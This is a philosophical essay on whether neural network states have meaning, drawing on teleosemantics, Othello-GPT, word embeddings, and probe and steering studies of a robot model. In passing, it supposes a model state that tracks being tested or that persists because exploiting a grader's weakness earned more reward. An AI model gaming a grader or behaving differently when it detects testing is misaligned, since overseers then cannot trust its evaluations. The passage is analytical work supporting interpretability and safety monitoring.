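According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), most supporters of teleosemantics think that functions come from a history of selection. Animals have hearts because past hearts kept their ancestors alive by pumping blood. Those hearts also made a thumping noise, but that didn't help anyone survive, so it isn't the heart's function. The philosopher Fred Dretske used functions to repair an earlier theory based on information. In his terminology, a state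 can't "indicate" a horse unless there is a horse, so false indication is impossible by definition. But a state can have the function of indicating horses and fail to perform it.

Training repeatedly changes one network, whereas natural selection acts on a population that reproduces. Several versions of teleosemantics allow for this difference. Dretske appealed to conditioning, and Justin Garson has argued that selection doesn't require copying, only that some things persist while others disappear. Training seems to qualify, since it keeps changes to the weights that lower the loss and corrects those that raise it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) also argues that the training of language models meets the requirement for selection.

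Teleosemantics differs from the strong form of the thesis because a training history includes much more than a training target. If training had produced both of our rent networks, the first hidden unit would have helped to lower the loss by combining area and distance in one network, and by measuring area alone in the other. The two units would therefore have different functions, even though their networks had the same target. A component's function depends on what it contributed, which depends on the architecture, the starting weights and the data.

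### From text to the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, use teleosemantics to ask whether a language model trained only on text can have internal states about things other than text. On their account, a state is about something in the world only if it carries information about that thing, perhaps through a long chain of causes, and training favoured the state because it carried that information. The first requirement is fairly easy to meet, because people write about the world. The information is indirect, but most of us also know about quarks only through what other people have said and written.

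Their main argument for the second requirement relies on preference training. Developers ask people to rank a model's answers, partly on truthfulness, then train the model towards the higher-ranked answers. Internal states that help the model give true answers persist because they track facts, so tracking facts becomes their function. The model needn't be very accurate. A prey animal's alarm can have the function of indicating predators even if most alarms are false, because missing a predator does far more harm than fleeing needlessly.

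Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that predicting text can sometimes be enough. There are many more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so tracking the situation is usually more efficient than memorizing the wordings. Their best example is Othello-GPT, a transformer trained only to predict moves in records of the board game Othello. Researchers found directions in its activations for whether a square was empty or held the current player's or the opponent's piece. When they changed a square in the activations from the opponent's to the current player's, the predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. These directions therefore affect the predictions, and training presumably kept them because they made the predictions better. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit this argument to games and other areas with similarly strict structure.

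The example also shows why a researcher's label can be slightly wrong. A direction for "mine" is active on black pieces on black's turn and on white pieces on white's turn, so someone looking for "black" would find a signal that reversed every turn. In a 2026 summary of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the contents of a network's states may not match human concepts at all.

Mallory's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* applies teleosemantics to a simpler system and arrives at a narrower kind of content. A word embedding is a vector that stands for a word. Mallory discussed Word2Vec, which learns these vectors by predicting which words occur near each other, in a talk of the same title announced by Umeå University. Mallory argues that a word's vector describes the contexts in which the word appears. On this view, the vector for "coffee" is about the words that appear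 around "coffee", not about the drink.

Mallory also classifies word embeddings as "pushmi-pullyu" representations, a term from the philosopher Ruth Millikan. *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* explains that such a representation both describes a state of affairs and directs an action. For example, a hen's food call signals that there is food and directs her chicks to come. Similarly, the vector for "coffee" could both describe the word's contexts and make words such as "cup" more likely in the output.

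### The label or its cause

Training rewards a model for matching labels, which makes it doubtful that its states are about the world. A frog's ancestors, by contrast, survived because they caught flies and not just things that looked like flies, since a drifting seed gives a frog no food. A language model that writes a convincing falsehood gets the same reward as one that writes the truth if the judge accepts both. If judges accept fluent wrong answers more often than clumsy ones, as in our earlier example, training will also favour states that track fluency.

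*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) concludes that the features of pretrained language models represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) argues that nothing guarantees a connection with the world, because people can freely alter both the training text and the ratings. The second argument seems weaker, because someone who has learned only falsehoods about uranium still has beliefs about uranium, and a state can have a function without being guaranteed to perform it.

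A defender of Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that the label is only one link in a causal chain. If judges look up the facts and choose true answers 95% of the time, they usually choose an answer because it is true. The facts then help explain why training kept the states that tracked them. Flies likewise help explain the frog's reaction, even though the frog responds to a small dark shape on its retina. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether the frog's state represents flies, food or small dark moving things, so the ambiguity arises for animals as well as machines.

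This reply works best where labels are accurate. Where judges make systematic mistakes and a state matches their judgments, tracking the truth can't explain why training kept that state. If truth and human belief agree in every training case, the training history may not settle which one the state represents. The two imagined reporters in the diamond example, the direct translator and the human simulator, would have been equally successful in training.

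The gap is smaller when a model is trained on the actual results of its actions. Coelho Mollo and Millière point to robot models whose training connects perception, action and success. Whether a robot has dropped a cup doesn't depend on how it describes the event. But many robots also learn by copying recorded demonstrations, and then their immediate target is again a recording.

### Can a hidden unit inherit a function?

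Hearts get their function from natural selection by contributing to the survival of the whole animal. A hidden unit could likewise get a function from the loss of the whole network, so its lack of a separate training target isn't an obstacle for teleosemantics.

We have to show that the unit contributed to the network's output during training, and that this contribution explains why training kept it. Some information in a trained network may be left over from its starting weights, since even the random particle-detector networks contained a good deal of information. Other information may be a by-product, as thumping is a by-product of the heart's pumping. Ablation can show that a unit contributes to the output today, but not what it contributed while training was shaping its weights. To find that out, researchers would need to examine copies of the network saved during training.

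Functions can also change. Penguins' flippers descend from wings, but they no longer have the function of flight. For this reason, the "modern history" theories described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy base function only on recent selection. A similar change can happen when developers turn a language model into a reward model. A state that first persisted because it helped to predict text may now persist because it helps to predict raters' choices, or because the new training hasn't removed it. In the second case, the old function may have lapsed according to a modern-history theory, even if a probe can still read the same information.

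### A network assembled by chance

Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a "Swamp LLM", an untrained language model whose random starting weights happen to be identical to those of a fully trained model. The name comes from a thought experiment in which lightning strikes a swamp and creates an exact copy of a man. They accept that the model's states would mean nothing. It has no history of selection, so its states have no functions, and nothing makes some of its outputs correct and others incorrect. Even brief fine-tuning could start to change this.

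A model that had the same weights by accident would give the same answers as the trained one, and every probe, ablation and steering vector would give the same result on both. If only the trained model's states have meanings, then knowing those meanings can't help us predict the network's behavior once we know its weights. This is awkward for anyone who wants to use the meanings in a safety monitor.

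*Teleosemantics & Swampman* records a dispute about whether teleosemantics can avoid this conclusion. One participant says such a being's thoughts could have meaning, because we could still understand them as optimized to match the world. Another objects that this would no longer be teleosemantics, since the meaning wouldn't come from the being's actual history.

Defenders of the historical view can reply that we'll never encounter a model that got its weights by accident, and that a downloaded copy of a trained model doesn't count as one, because training explains why it has those weights. They can also say that meaning is supposed to explain why a component exists, as well as predict what it will do, and that the components of an accidental model have no such explanation.

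Weights set by hand are a more realistic difficulty. We made up the weights of the rent network, for example, but it still seems natural to say that $h_2$ indicates how central a flat is, and that $h_2$ is wrong if someone enters the wrong distance. A historical theory could trace this function to the designer's intentions, but then training would no longer be the only source of functions in a network.

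### Functions from deployment

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference abstract, argues that people's intentions are a better source of functions for AI systems than training is. "Etiological" functions are those that come from a causal history. A system has a "deployment function" if people design, deploy or use it for some purpose. A chatbot that a company uses to answer factual questions has that function even if its developers trained it only to predict text. A component's function is what it does to help the system serve its purpose.

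One objection is that engineers don't know what most components do and so can't intend anything for them. The abstract's counterexample is Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plates that resist fractures. The Romans knew nothing about these plates, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea. Forming the plates was the minerals' function because it helped to give the Romans what they wanted.

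This account allows for error without appealing to training. If a component helps a chatbot answer questions by carrying information about some fact, it misrepresents the fact when it fails to carry that information. The abstract also argues that deployment functions suit interpretability research better, since researchers usually want to know how a network performs the tasks we now use it for.

The maths-trained critic, which was far too confident about obscure factual questions, shows the appeal of the view that a component gets its meaning from its present use. The critic's training history gives no clear standard for judging its estimates on such questions. But if a company used the critic to decide which factual answers to trust, the critic's estimates would plainly be wrong.

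Deployment functions make meaning depend on the user. Suppose landlords under-report their rents, and both a tax office and a tenants' association use the rent network. The tax office wants to predict what landlords will declare, while the association wants to know what they charge. The same output would represent declared rent for the tax office and actual rent for the association. A defender of deployment functions can accept this, because other instruments work the same way. A barometer indicates air pressure in a weather station, and essentially the same device indicates altitude in an aeroplane.

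The theory seems to have more trouble with states that serve nobody's purpose. Safety researchers want to know whether a model represents that it is being tested, or that a grader has a particular weakness. Such a state may contribute nothing to what users or developers want, and then it has no deployment function and the theory gives it no content. It would have a function if a state's function were whatever it contributes to the model's actual behaviour, but the abstract rejects this weaker notion because it leaves no room for malfunction. Training history can supply a function if the state persisted because exploiting the grader earned more reward.

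Appealing to people's intentions also risks circularity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that intentions already have meaning, so a theory of where meaning first comes from can't rely on them. Circularity would be a serious flaw in a theory of the human mind, but it is less of a problem for a theory of artifacts, whose makers and users already have minds.

### Maps inside a network

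A map of a city can represent its streets because the lines on the map are arranged like the streets. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, asks whether a language model's activations can represent the world in a similar way. The activations would have to preserve relations between the things they represent. For example, if an event happened between two others, its activation should lie between theirs along some direction.

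Researchers have found several such correspondences. Prompts that mention similar colours produce somewhat similar activations in language models such as BERT, and a linear probe can recover the dates of events and the locations of landmarks from larger models. But with enough freedom to choose which activation stands for which thing, we can match almost any structure to almost any other. Williams therefore argues that the network must also exploit the correspondence, in a way that explains its success at some task.

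His biological example is the place cells in a rat's brain. Each is most active in a particular location, and cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together. According to several models of navigation, the rat finds a short route by running through the connections between these cells before it moves. If the connections didn't match the layout of the maze, the route would be worse, so the match would explain the rat's success.

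A similar test could work for dates. Suppose a language model decides which of two events came first by comparing their positions along the direction for time. Swapping the positions should then reverse its answer, and events whose positions are in the wrong order should produce wrong answers. The accidental model would pass this test too. This account can explain error without a training history, since a map can match a city overall and still misplace one street.

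Williams points out that exploitation is harder to establish for a model that only reads and writes text. Its activations for colour words might match the colours only because words for similar colours occur in similar sentences. If the model succeeds because its activations match how the words are used, it may represent facts about words, as Mallory argues word embeddings do. Even the calculation in which the vector for "king", minus "man" plus "woman", comes out near "queen" could reflect differences in how people use the four words. Williams concludes that it is a serious empirical possibility that these models represent the world, but that finding a correspondence isn't enough to show that they do.

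Both historical and structural theories must explain what makes a state about words or about the world. In a historical theory, the answer depends on which of the two explains why training kept the state, while in a structural theory it depends on which explains the model's success now. The structural version is easier to test on a finished network, because researchers can change the activations and see which tasks the network gets worse at.

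### One robot, several verdicts

Researchers who publish criteria for "this represents X" don't all mean the same thing by "represents". Freiesleben uses the word in its scientific sense, and requires a part of a model to be active on instances of a concept and to play the concept's role in predictions. In Newton's law of gravity, for example, the variable $m$ represents mass because increasing it increases the predicted pull. We can say this without asking about the history of $m$ or whether it has a function.

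Harding's criteria of information, use and possible misrepresentation are closer to teleosemantics, but they apply to one task at a time. The network must use the information to perform the task under study, so a state could represent a word's grammatical number when the model completes a sentence but not when it translates one. Yetman objects that this makes claims about representation less general, and so less useful as explanations. But the restriction seems sensible for safety, because a monitor tested on one task may not work on another.

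A recent experiment on a robot makes the differences easier to see. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, studied a model called π0.5, which receives camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. They trained a linear probe to predict what fraction of the time needed for a task was left, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. They distinguish three claims:

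- Progress is weakly decodable if a probe can predict it on inputs like those it trained on.
- It is strongly decodable if the same probe still gives the right answer when the researchers change something that progress depends on.
- It is steerable if moving the activation along the probe's direction makes the robot act as if it were at a different point in the task.

On ordinary inputs, the probe on the first layer accounted for 95% of the variation in progress. The researchers then changed the instruction but not the images, for example from putting a pear on the plate to putting an apple on it. A robot that is halfway through moving the pear has made little progress with the apple, but the probe's output hardly changed. The probe was apparently estimating progress from the images alone.

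Bhardwaj and colleagues trained another probe on a later layer and included examples with changed instructions, labelled as no progress. This probe did respond to the instruction, but on ordinary inputs it accounted for only 33% of the variation. It may also have learned something simpler than progress, such as whether the instruction matches what the robot is doing, since every mismatch in its training data had the same label.

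To test steering, Bhardwaj and colleagues added a 20% change in progress along the first probe's direction at the first layer. Probes on later layers didn't detect the change, and the robot's movements didn't become more like those it would make later in the task. They conclude that progress isn't steerable. That is probably too general, because they steered with a probe whose output hadn't depended on the instruction, at only one layer and on only five demonstrations. The robot could still use information about progress that is stored elsewhere.

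Sion (2026) makes this caution explicit in *Before the Choice*, stating as a principle that a failed test is evidence about the particular method and cases and doesn't show that a representation is absent. Sion studies whether language models represent the results of actions they don't choose, and separates three claims: that the activations contain information about a possible future, that the model actively works that future out, and that the information influences the model's choice.

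An unchosen future is hard to study because a probe can often reconstruct it from other information. In one of Sion's tests, a probe could find the right answer by elimination once it had identified the option that the model chose. Sion then built pairs of situations in which the model made the same choice among the same options, and the activation vectors that served as labels for the options were identical, but a different unchosen option led onward. A decoder given only the choice and those labels must give the same answer in both situations, so it can't be right more than half the time. Probes on activations recorded just before the choice were right 52.1% of the time, not significantly better than chance ($p = 0.18$).

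Time remaining is also a fact about the future, so Sion's distinctions apply to the robot. The table compares several accounts of the first probe's direction.

| Account | What it requires | Does the direction qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Freiesleben | It varies with progress and plays the role of progress in the output | It varies with progress, but steering found no such role |
| Harding | Information, use in the task and possible error | Only information |
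| Sion | Separate evidence for content, active computation and influence on choice | Some evidence for content, though the probe may reconstruct progress from the images |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | Training kept it because it carried information about progress | Unlikely, if it never affected the movements |
| Williams | It mirrors the order of the task, and the robot exploits this | It mirrors the order, but there is no sign that the robot exploits it |
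| *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* | It helps the system do what people use it for | It depends on what counts as the system |

The last verdict is unsettled because Bhardwaj and colleagues also used the probe as an alarm. If the probe's estimate of the remaining task is much higher than the elapsed time would suggest, the robot has probably stalled. The alarm worked about as well as leading methods for detecting unfamiliar situations. If engineers installed it, the direction would help them catch stalled robots by carrying information about progress, so on the deployment account it would represent progress.

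Suppose the robot gets stuck in poor light and the probe's output indicates that the task is nearly finished. On the deployment account, the direction has misrepresented the robot's progress, at least if we count the alarm as part of the system. On Harding's account, the robot had no representation of progress that could be wrong, and the error is in the probe.
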